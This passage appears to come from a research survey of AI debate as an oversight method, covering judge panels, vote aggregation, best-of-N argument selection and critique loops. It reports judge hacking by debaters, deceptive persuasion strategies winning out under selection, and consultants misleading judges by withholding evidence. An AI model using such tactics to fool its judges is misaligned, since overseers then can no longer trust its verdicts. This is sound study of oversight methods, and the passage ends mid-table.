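If one model repeats its own mistakes, the natural remedy is to ask several different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The main task was natural language inference, where the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each item, 100 people gave labels, and the majority label counted as correct.

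Kohli expresses the panel's independence as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, this is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even unlimited similar judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. The first five judges provided 90% of what all nine did.

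The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8% alone. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. These methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct labels.

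Some of the correlation could arise because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer groups. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

Using models from different developers still helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labeling, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Replacing a judge with a model from a new family is therefore likely to help more than giving an existing model a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be worthwhile despite correlated errors, particularly when nobody knows in advance which member is best.

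Panels can also make verdicts more stable without necessarily making them more accurate. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether judges kept the same preference when the order of the answers was swapped and whether their preferences formed a coherent ranking. Panels improved these measures by up to 15%. Having a judge write its own criteria for a question before comparing answers reduced inconsistency after a swap by 16.1%, while deeper reasoning helped only slightly.

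### Groups of human judges

Human judges gained far more from voting. In Khan and colleagues' main human test, four to eight people judged each question under each protocol, so the researchers could calculate what groups of different sizes would have decided. Accuracy in debate rose from 88% for individuals to between 95% and 98% for groups, peaking at six votes. The test had only 47 questions, so the groups got about one or two wrong.

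The best rules used the judges' confidence as well as their choice of answer. Confidence-weighted voting adds up the judges' confidence in each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. Suppose two judges favor answer 1 with 55% and 60% confidence, and a third favors answer 2 with 95%. A majority vote picks answer 1, but confidence-weighted voting picks answer 2, because the totals are 55 + 60 + 5 = 120 for answer 1 and 45 + 40 + 95 = 180 for answer 2. Weighting by confidence is an improvement only if confident judges are right more often.

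A majority of three independent votes, each 88% accurate, would be right 96% of the time, so the human errors behaved much more like independent ones than the model's did. This may be because people differ from one another. Khan and colleagues also suggest that combining judgments may offset mistakes by the debaters who defend the correct answer. Their error analysis makes this plausible, since poor use of evidence by the correct debater contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts in debate, while a judge's inattention contributed to 25%. But more votes on the same transcript cannot supply a quotation that the debater left out. When errors come mainly from weak arguments, it may be better to spend money on a second debate about the same question than on more verdicts on the first.

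Carro and colleagues also found their highest human accuracy with weighted voting. Weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterward. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before and 62.5% afterward.

Most of that 20-point rise came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges in the combined sample were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added about 4 points and majority voting about 1. The percentages would fit a sample of 72 groups, and the two voting rules would then differ by only two groups. Carro and colleagues assembled the groups afterward from individual answers, so members had no influence on one another's votes.

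### Panels that discuss the debate

Judges could also talk to one another before deciding. A judge who noticed an unanswered objection could then point it out to the others instead of only casting one vote. But discussion can spread errors, and it makes the final votes less independent.

Carro and colleagues compared discussion with voting among model judges. They used prompts to give each judge either a true or a false belief about the topic, and built panels in which judges with one belief outnumbered the others by one. The panels of identical models used only Claude Sonnet 4. After reading the debate, the judges either voted independently or discussed it over three rounds, sometimes with an instruction to reach a consensus.

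| Panel and method | After the debate | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models, discussion without consensus | 51% | 50% |
| Three identical models, forced consensus | 49% | 44% |
| Seven identical models, discussion without consensus | 51% | 48% |
| Seven diverse models, discussion without consensus | 58% | 64% |

Forced consensus significantly reduced accuracy. Most of the loss occurred in panels where the majority began with the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The improvement for diverse seven-judge panels was also significant. The difference for diverse three-judge panels was smaller and could have been due to chance.

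Voting without discussion produced no significant gain for model panels. The accuracy of majority votes by three judges rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and that of weighted votes from 52.5% to 55.3%. Expanding the panels to seven made no significant difference. However, the test was deliberately difficult, because most judges in half the panels had received the same false belief, which a majority vote would normally preserve. The results show how voting works when a panel shares a bias, and are weaker evidence about panels whose members err for different reasons. Carro and colleagues did not test voting with diverse panels.

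Conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority's view, explains much of what happened in the discussions. In panels of three identical models, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rate rose to 53.8% for the minority and fell to 5.1% for the majority.

Conformity would help if judges in the minority gave way more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The opposite happened in panels of seven identical models, where minority judges abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. The diverse judges differed in both their underlying models and the demographic personas in their prompts, so the experiment can't show which of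 these mattered.

Discussion did not clearly improve human judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people whose discussion partners were two models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

Yang and colleagues report much larger effects from discussion between two model judges. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger one made final decisions up to 31.7 points more accurate than first-round ones. But their program recorded an A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing unreadable answers with readable ones. Recording unreadable answers as A could also look like position bias, so any program that counts votes should log them separately.

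### Juries against debaters that exploit the judge

Correlated errors become more dangerous when a debater trains against the judge and learns to exploit them. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, following *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

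Suppose a manipulative argument has a 30% chance of fooling each of three judges, and the majority decides. If the judges' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that the argument fools at least two of them is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. With five judges, the chance that it fools a majority falls to about 16%. If all the judges share the same weakness, the chance remains 30% however many judges there are.

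Repeated votes by one judge do little to stop a model from learning to exploit that judge. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times for every solution and used the share of favorable votes as the reward. A solution that won six of eight votes received 0.75, and the critic, if there was one, received 0.25. Averaging the votes gives a less noisy reward than a single verdict and keeps more information than a majority decision. But without a critic, the model still learned to exploit the judge, because all eight votes came from the same judge and shared its weaknesses.

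Diverse juries should do better, but the evidence is indirect. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed positions and did not train them against the panels, so their results describe ordinary debates, not the worst case. Kohli's 51 unanimous errors show that models from seven developers already make the same mistakes on ordinary questions, so a debater under training may find arguments that fool all of them. A convincing test would train debaters against one jury and measure how often their arguments also fooled judges not used in training.

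### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Instead of adding votes, a developer can improve the judge. An easy way is to put worked examples in its prompt, each a debate transcript followed by the correct verdict. Khan and colleagues took their examples from debates between people. They balanced them so that the correct answer was A as often as B, since an unbalanced set could teach the judge to favor one letter.

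With two to four examples, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 points, slightly more than with majority voting. Beyond four, accuracy leveled off or fell, depending on the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the researchers added examples. Debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better as examples than random ones, and worse when there were more than four, although the researchers had expected them to be especially instructive.

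These results conflict with the 2024 Google DeepMind experiments, in which up to six examples brought no significant improvement. The judges and tasks differed, so either finding may be specific to its setting. Examples also make every call longer. Khan and colleagues limited each one to 1,600 tokens, so four examples could add 6,400 tokens to a prompt whose own transcript is at most 900 words.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from human debates. Training it to output only the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1, a stronger judge, but training it to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that imitating human reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh the arguments effectively itself.

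Training on correct letters requires debates with known answers, and it doesn't show the judge how close each debate was. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and their confidence levels, taken from two earlier human studies that covered debates and consultancies. The judge became more accurate on new transcripts, and its probabilities were more realistic. However, a model trained on human verdicts may also learn the mistakes in them.

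Arnesen and colleagues planned to train debaters using the judge's confidence in a debater's side as the reward, so they needed realistic probabilities. A judge that is nearly always certain gives almost the same reward to a slightly better argument and a much better one. They also wanted to correct the original model's tendency to agree with consultants, which it did 72% of the time. The fine-tuned judge wrote out its confidence as a number, but the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were more accurate than that number.

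Later work supports training judges, though mostly outside debates with two assigned answers. Feng and colleagues found that most specialized fine-tuning made judges of chatbot answers more consistent. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train their critic model, which learned to classify mathematical solutions accurately as correct or incorrect. They then rewarded the critic for convincing the original, untrained judge of the right verdict. It learned to do this only slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback. An untrained judge can therefore limit what a debate achieves, even when another participant can recognize the truth.

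Accuracy may also depend on whether the judge checks the claims it reads. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The judge checked the critic's claims in those three, but in the other two it tended to summarize the disagreement without checking who was right. With only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis, but a fine-tuning experiment could test it by training judges to check claims.

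### Abstaining when confidence is low

An overseer can set aside verdicts with low confidence as well as those that change after a swap. The share of verdicts that remain is called coverage, and accuracy figures are comparable only at the same coverage.

In debates where the human judge asked no questions, Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence. This kept 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. In 100 debates, about 61 of the 65 kept verdicts would be correct. About 27 of the 35 rejected verdicts must then have been correct too, so a second judge would have to be right in more than 77% of those debates to improve on the first.

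The rejected verdicts were fairly accurate because the human judges were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% confident, for example, its verdicts are correct 80% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found the same pattern at lower accuracy. Without a threshold, 61.3% of human verdicts were correct. Requiring a confidence of at least 75 on a 100-point scale raised this to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

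Model judges' verdicts are harder to filter by confidence. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in both debate and consultancy. Even its most confident verdicts were not highly accurate, especially in consultancy, though accuracy was higher in debate at every level of coverage. They expected the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained as a chatbot, to give more realistic probabilities, but its position bias was so strong that it always chose A.

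Correlated errors weaken agreement among several votes as a signal of accuracy, so it is not necessarily safer than a model's stated probability. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. A threshold on either confidence or agreement therefore needs checking against questions with known answers that resemble the ones the judge will face.

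### Spending six judge calls

Voting and swapping address different errors, and an overseer can use both methods. Taking three votes in each of two orders requires six judge calls per debate, which can take little compute compared with generating the debate.

To see why the calls should cover both orders, suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Breaking ties at random gives these results:

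| Use of judge calls | Chance of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| One vote in a random order | 65% |
| Six votes in one random order | 65% |
| Three votes in each order, counted together | 79% |

Taking six votes in one order mainly makes the judge's verdict in that order more consistent. The decision is nearly always right if the correct answer comes first and usually wrong if it comes second. Counting votes from both orders lets the position effects offset each other, so the judge's overall tendency to favor the correct answer decides most cases.

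The same method lowers accuracy if the judge leans toward the wrong answer overall. If the judge is right 60% of the time in one order and 10% in the other, a single vote in a random order is right 35% of the time, while the six combined votes are right only 21% of the time. The gain over many debates depends on how often the judge leans toward the right answer, so the 14-point improvement in the earlier example is not a forecast.

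The overseer should record the votes for each order separately before adding them up. A total of three votes to three could mean that the judge's votes were split in both orders, or that all three went to one debater in the first order and to the other after the swap. More votes might break the tie in the first case, but in the second they would probably produce another tie, so the debate should go to a different judge.

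To save calls, the judge can start with one vote in each order and continue to all six only if those two disagree. If the first two votes agree in 70 of 100 debates, the total is 70 × 2 + 30 × 6 = 320 calls instead of 600. But some of those early agreements will be accidental or wrong, and the judge will not recheck them.

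## Sampling several arguments and keeping the most persuasive

Extra verdicts cannot improve a transcript in which the debater with the correct answer argued badly. This was the most common problem behind wrong verdicts in the human debate trials by Khan and colleagues. Best-of-N sampling is meant to improve the arguments. For each turn, a debater writes N arguments, a preference model scores how persuasive each one is, and only the top-scoring argument enters the transcript. The preference model doesn't need the correct answer, so the method also works on questions without an answer key.

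### Selecting one argument

Khan and colleagues applied this procedure to each debater in each round, with N = 16 in their main experiments:

1. The debater reads the story, its assigned answer and the transcript so far. It writes 16 responses, each containing private reasoning followed by an argument.
2. A program removes the private reasoning, which the judge will never see.
3. The program looks up each quotation in the story and marks it as verified or unverified.
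4. The program adds each argument to its own copy of the transcript, beside a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
5. The preference model reads each copy, without the story, and answers A or B. The argument's score is the log-probability that the model assigns to the debater's letter.
6. The argument with the highest score enters the real transcript, and the program discards the other 15.

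The dummy reply is needed because both sides write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument is not yet available. It favors no candidate, but it also exposes none of their flaws, so an argument that a real opponent could easily refute may score as well as a sound one.

Khan and colleagues give an example with two scored candidates. Debater A had to show that a story's narrator, Corrigan, does not see a supposed alien named Gorb as a hero.

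| Evidence in the candidate argument | Log-probability of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigan suspects a scam and dismisses him with "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" | −0.00015 | 99.98% |
| Corrigan sees through the trick but can "appreciate his cleverness intellectually" | −0.0476 | 95.4% |

A log-probability of zero means certainty, so the first argument, whose score is closer to zero, goes into the transcript. The scores come without reasons, but the second argument may have lost because its quotation contains some praise for Gorb.

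Both candidates look like easy winners against the dummy reply, but the difference between them could matter against a real one. Their scores are about 8.8 and 3.0 in log-odds. If a strong rebuttal lowered either score by 4, the first argument would still have a 99% chance of winning, and the second only 27%. This calculation assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, which is doubtful because GPT-4-Turbo was often overconfident.

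The preference model and the main judge were both GPT-4-Turbo, but the judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, while the preference model had to answer with a single letter. Selection therefore favored arguments that made a good immediate impression.

### Position bias in the scores

A preference model can have a position bias, just as a judge can. But all 16 candidates for a turn appear in the same position, either Debater A or Debater B, so this bias shouldn't distort the selection.

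Let b be the effect of that position on the preference model's log-odds for the debater, and let e₁ and e₂ be the contributions of two candidate arguments. The difference between their scores in log-odds is:

(b + e₁) − (b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The bias cancels because it adds the same amount to both candidates' log-odds. For example, if e₁ is 1.0 and e₂ is 0.5, an unbiased model gives the candidates probabilities of 73% and 62%. A bias of 2 toward their position raises these to 95% and 92%, but the first candidate still ranks higher. Ranking by log-probability gives the same order, because log-probability rises with log-odds.

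As with swapping, this works only if the bias is constant. Otherwise, selection will favor the kinds of argument that gain most from their position. Even a constant bias remains in the scores, so they are not reliable estimates of a debater's chance of winning.

### Why selection could help the judge

Both debaters use best-of-N, so the wrong answer also gets a better defense. Judge accuracy rises only if the correct side improves more. This follows from the Elo formula if each debater has one rating for arguing correct answers, E_C, and another for arguing wrong ones, E_I. When two copies of a debater face each other, the predicted accuracy is:

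accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C) / 400))

Raising both ratings by 100 points leaves accuracy unchanged. Widening the gap between them from 100 to 200 points raises accuracy from 64% to 76%.

How much each side gains depends partly on how much its drafts vary in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the correct answer start at 1.0, a probability of 73%, and the standard deviation in log-odds is 0.7 for the correct side and 0.4 for the wrong side. Selection by the correct side then raises the log-odds by 1.24, and selection by the wrong side lowers them by 0.71, so the probability of a correct verdict rises to 82%. With the standard deviations reversed, it would fall to 62%.

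Khan and colleagues found that the preference model's probabilities varied much more among the wrong side's candidates. Probabilities are a poor measure of variation near 100%, so this may not mean that accuracy should fall. The two arguments about Gorb are less than 5 percentage points apart, yet they differ by 5.8 in log-odds. The difference between 50% and 55% is only 0.2 in log-odds.

The correct side should also gain more over several rounds, because the source text usually contains more support for the correct answer and an opponent can point out what a misleading quotation omits. In line with this, the preference model's scores rose from round to round for correct debaters and fell for incorrect ones.

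### The tournament and the accuracy test

To test the effect, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The number of sampled arguments ranged from 1 to 32, and some debaters also rewrote their arguments after criticism. The debaters competed in a Swiss tournament, which pairs opponents with similar records in each round. It took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed to play every possible pair. In each match, the two debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

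Debaters had higher tournament ratings when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's tournament rating. They needed new questions because a debater's chance success on the first set could otherwise have affected both its rating and the measured judge accuracy.

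The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although the selection had used neither model's preferences, so the gains were not just due to preferences specific to GPT-4-Turbo. However, different models can share weaknesses, so the selection may still have favored tricks that work on all three.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. The underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, and a more capable model might help a judge in ways that selection does not. Khan and colleagues also made the more relevant comparison, keeping the model fixed and changing only N, for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Accuracy again rose with persuasiveness.

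Evidence that selection helps human judges is much weaker. Before their final test, Khan and colleagues ran smaller human trials with GPT-4 models, some without selection and others with best-of-4. Across these trials and the final test, which used best-of-16, human accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions, prompts and word limits differed between trials, which could have hidden a modest benefit. Accuracy was lower with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters, even though both used best-of-N, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than selection for human judges.

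Debate can also work well without selection. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the published code with GPT-4-Turbo and N = 1. The judge was right in 33 of 40 debates (82.5%), compared with 16 of 40 questions when it saw no arguments. The standard error on the debate result is about 6 points, which is too imprecise to show whether best-of-16 would have improved accuracy. The whole experiment, including consultancy and other conditions, cost about $60.

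### Why persuasive consultants mislead the judge

In consultancy, the same selection lowered judge accuracy. If consultants win with probability w_C when defending correct answers and w_I when defending wrong ones, accuracy is:

accuracy = (w_C + 1 − w_I) / 2

The correct side may have little room to improve. In Fleming's results without selection, the judge accepted 39 of 40 correct answers (w_C = 97.5%) and 27 of 40 wrong ones (w_I = 67.5%), so accuracy was (97.5% + 32.5%) / 2 = 65%. (Fleming's own table gives 57.5%, which does not match these counts.) Selection could raise w_C by at most 2.5 points, but w_I by up to 32.5. If it raised them to 100% and 90%, accuracy would fall to 55%.

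Khan and colleagues suggest that the imbalance comes from how developers train chatbots. Training on human ratings teaches a model to argue well for correct answers and discourages it from defending wrong ones. This leaves more room for selection to improve arguments for wrong answers, partly because sampling several arguments can turn up deceptive approaches that the model would not usually take.

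Debate limits this effect because an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing evidence. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can quote lines that support it and leave out the passage that disproves it. In 74% of the human judges' errors in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant.

The reversal can also happen when a model is not assigned an answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model without a critic to write its own solutions, and it became more convincing while its accuracy fell.

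*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tested a related setup in which agents revealed small parts of an image to a judge that had to identify it. The experiment varied how strongly the agents optimized for winning by using quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the best. With a fixed judge, stronger optimization reduced accuracy in consultancy but left it about the same in debate. This supports the idea that an opponent protects the judge, but not that more persuasive agents make the judge more accurate. Debate was also only slightly more accurate than combining the judge's verdicts on randomly revealed parts of the image.

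### Choosing N, temperature and preference model

Direct matches between versions of the same model show how much a larger N helped. The figures are the share of debates won by the version with the larger N.

| Debater | N compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% |
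| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% |

Khan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-Turbo's gains leveled off beyond N = 16. In these matches, it gained little even between 8 and 16, and the difference is well within random error. Anyone using a similarly strong debater could start with N = 8, which requires generating half as many arguments as N = 16.

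Some slowing is expected. If draft quality is normally distributed, the best draft is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean with 4 samples, 1.42 with 8, 1.77 with 16 and 2.07 with 32. This pattern would make the gains smaller but wouldn't stop them completely. The preference model's scores may have become less useful near the top, where several arguments all have probabilities close to 100%.

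Temperature may also have contributed. Sampling more arguments is useful only if they differ, so Khan and colleagues raised the debater's temperature from 0.4 for a single argument to 0.8 for 2 to 16 arguments. At N = 32 they used 1.0, which they thought might have made the arguments too varied. The comparison between 16 and 32 therefore changes both the number of arguments and the temperature. They ran the preference model at temperature zero, which keeps randomness in its output from affecting the ranking.

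Khan and colleagues recommend using the same model as both the preference model and the judge. When they selected arguments with the base version of GPT-4 and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and increased less clearly with debater skill. They concluded that the two models rated different arguments as persuasive.

This is weak evidence about mismatched models in general, because the base model was an unusually poor judge that always chose A. A constant bias would cancel out, but a model with such a strong preference may also barely respond to the arguments. The analysis also reused the debaters' old ratings, even though changing the preference model could have changed their skill.

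A matching model also has a drawback, because it finds the arguments most likely to persuade this judge, including those that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Developers can check for this by giving some of the finished debates to a different judge. If accuracy rises only with the judge that guided the selection, the gain probably won't carry over to other judges.

### The cost of best-of-16

If two debaters each sample 16 arguments per round for three rounds, a debate requires 16 × 2 × 3 = 96 scored arguments, of which the judge sees six. Khan and colleagues also generated three candidates for every argument they needed, so that enough would meet the word limit, which raises the total to as many as 288 generated arguments per debate. A test on 400 questions would take 38,400 scored arguments and up to 115,200 generated ones.

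Scoring uses relatively few tokens because each of the 96 calls reads a transcript of at most 900 words and produces one token. Generation uses more because the debater has to read the story and write private reasoning as well as an argument. At 7,000 tokens per story, 288 separate calls would process about 2 million tokens of story text. Requesting all the candidates for a turn in one call would reduce this to six readings, or 42,000 tokens, if the provider charges for the prompt only once.

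Debaters can generate the candidate arguments for a round in parallel, but the rounds must run in order because each debater needs to see the arguments selected in the previous round. Best-of-N therefore adds much more computation than waiting time.

Selection can partly make up for using a weaker model as the debater. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 finished fourth in the tournament, while GPT-4-Turbo without selection finished eleventh. In a separate tournament, Claude 2.1 with best-of-8 clearly beat Claude 2.1 with 8 or 32 example debates in its prompt. Best-of-N was also more persuasive than rewriting with the same number of calls.

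### Persuasive falsehoods and the judge's quirks

The preference model gives an argument a higher score for anything that makes a favorable verdict more likely, including features that shouldn't affect the verdict. Suppose the score is the sum of the argument's real quality and an unrelated feature, such as a confident tone, and that the two vary independently by the same amount. Then, on average, half of the increase in score from selection comes from the unrelated feature. In debate, both sides can use a confident tone, so the effects may cancel. Other features favor the wrong side. For example, if precise figures raise the score, a debater willing to invent them has an advantage.

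Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected debating strategies over 20 generations, starting with 35 short prompts in seven categories, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, they tested the prompts against each other in debates about stories from the same reading-comprehension dataset, dropped the less persuasive half of each category, and had a model write variations on the rest. Rational strategies led for most of one run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimizing for persuasion alone.

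They also found that more persuasive strategies led to higher judge accuracy, with a correlation of 0.892 in one condition. That condition used a small model and only ten questions. It also included deliberately inept strategies, which probably strengthened the correlation by adding debaters that did badly on both measures. The result is stronger evidence for avoiding incompetent debaters than for making good ones more persuasive.

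The experiment also included a method similar to best-of-N, which generated the same number of strategies without repeated selection. The evolved strategies rated 132 Elo points higher on average, which predicts a win rate of about 68%. Repeated selection can therefore produce more persuasive strategies than a single round of sampling, but it also gives deceptive strategies more time to develop.

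An argument's score in isolation may be a poor guide to how well it will do in a debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a GPT-5 model compared pairs of arguments and consistently preferred those in which a debater argued against its prior belief. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence. Yet the paper's main finding was that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. A model's beliefs can be wrong, so an argument against them is not necessarily false.

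*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a 2026 study, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open-weight models as judges. One model proposed a solution to a task with a checkable answer, and another criticized it. For each candidate solution, the critic generated several criticisms and kept the one that most reduced the judge's approval. The proposer then kept the solution that held up best against these criticisms. With ten candidates at each stage, this would take 10 solutions and 100 criticisms per task.

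Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40%, but in some cases it also led to judge hacking. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimizing the critic added little. These gains are not directly comparable with those of Khan and colleagues, because the proposer could choose a different answer. In a debate with assigned answers, selection changes only how well each debater defends its side.

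Best-of-N is also a limited test of what training would do. If a manipulative tactic appears in one of every 1,000 drafts, a sample of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including it, but training can make the tactic routine once it is rewarded. Best-of-16 should still reveal weaknesses that the debater already exploits fairly often, since a tactic that appears in one of every ten drafts has an 81% chance of being in the sample.

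### Concessions

Measured accuracy can rise simply because debaters give up. Let c be the share of debates in which the debater with the wrong answer concedes, and let a be the judge's accuracy in the rest. If the judge is always right after a concession, then:

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If a judge is 72% accurate in debates without a concession, concessions in 10% of all debates raise its measured accuracy to 74.8%, and concessions in 30% raise it to 80.4%, even though the judge is no better at evaluating arguments.

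Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer its own prompt, which included advice on deception. Accuracy improved, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending a wrong answer, so they returned to identical prompts for both sides. Identical prompts also prevented differences in style from revealing the answer to the judge, and made the method usable when nobody knows which side is wrong.

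One minor edit to the consultant's prompt caused the consultant to concede on an additional 3% of questions. Having the debater restate its assigned answer before arguing reduced concessions, particularly for Claude 2.1. The choice of questions also mattered, because a long story contains lines that seem to support a wrong answer, while a wrong answer in mathematics may be impossible to defend convincingly.

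For these reasons, Khan and colleagues chose their prompts by Elo rating instead of judge accuracy. A concession raises judge accuracy but usually loses the debate, which lowers the rating.

Best-of-N should itself reduce concessions, because a draft that contains a concession will score badly and lose to any draft without one. Fewer concessions would tend to lower measured accuracy, so the rise that Khan and colleagues observed with larger N is unlikely to result from more concessions. Selection cannot remove concessions when a model concedes in all 16 drafts, so researchers should count the remaining concessions and report accuracy without those debates.

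### How general the claim is

Some early readers thought the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, overstated the findings. The experiments covered one reading task in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Someone who saw only the title, perhaps a person working on AI policy, might conclude that making models more persuasive generally leads to more truthful answers. One suggestion was to change "leads" to "led". Others defended the title as normal for a research paper.

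The researchers agreed that the abstract needed more caveats, and pointed out that the appendix included failures on other tasks. The published abstract limits the claim about debate helping judges to "the QuALITY comprehension task", but the title did not change.

Another reader was surprised that "more persuasive" meant selecting among samples, not training against the judge. The researchers considered best-of-N a reasonable approximation of moderate reinforcement learning, but accepted that actual training could apply much more pressure. They also said they would not be surprised if people debating before a model judge found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

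A further limitation is that Khan and colleagues used chatbots whose training had encouraged truthful answers, which may explain part of the advantage of arguing for the correct side. They tried the base version of GPT-4 as a debater, but it followed the instructions too poorly to be useful. A model trained to deceive might argue equally well for either answer, and selecting its most persuasive arguments would then not help the judge.

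## Having a critic improve the argument or advise the judge

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the debater has already written, so if all 16 drafts miss the best quotation in the story, the chosen one will too. A critic that has also read the story might notice the omission. Its comments can go to the debater, who rewrites the argument before the judge sees it, or straight to the judge.

### How critique and refinement works

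Khan and colleagues tested the version in which the comments go to the debater. For each debater in each round, the procedure is:

1. The debater writes an argument, and a program marks its quotations as verified or unverified.
2. A critic with access to the story writes several critiques. It knows which answer the debater has to defend, but not which answer is correct.
3. A preference model reads the debate and one critique at a time, without the story, and answers Y or N to whether the critique would help the debater. The critique's score is the log-probability of Y.
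4. The debater receives the highest-scoring critique and rewrites the argument.
5. The rewritten argument enters the transcript.

The critic's main task is to suggest better quotations. It is also instructed to point out quotations that are unverified, repeated or accidentally helpful to the opponent. In the debate about Teena, for example, debater A quoted the line about sandwiches in all three rounds, which a critic following these instructions should have flagged.

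With only one critique, there is nothing to select in step 3, so the procedure is equivalent to one turn of Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model comments on its own output and rewrites it.

Critique and refinement can also be combined with best-of-N. With N = 4 and eight critiques, the debater writes four drafts and the judge's preference model keeps the most persuasive one. The critic writes eight critiques of that draft, and the debater uses the most helpful one to write four new versions. The most persuasive of these enters the transcript. For N arguments and C critiques, the number of calls to the debater and critic is:

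calls = 2N + C

Generating four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites takes 16 calls, the same as best-of-16. The preference models score all 16 outputs, so the number of scoring calls is also the same.

The procedure chooses only among the rewrites, so it discards the original draft even if the draft was more persuasive than all of them. Keeping the draft as a fifth candidate would require no extra calls, since the preference model has already scored it.

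### Rewriting compared with best-of-N

The tournament by Khan and colleagues included several direct matches between these methods. Each figure in the table below is the share of debates won by the first version, and the numbers in brackets are calls per argument.

| Debater | First version | Second version | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
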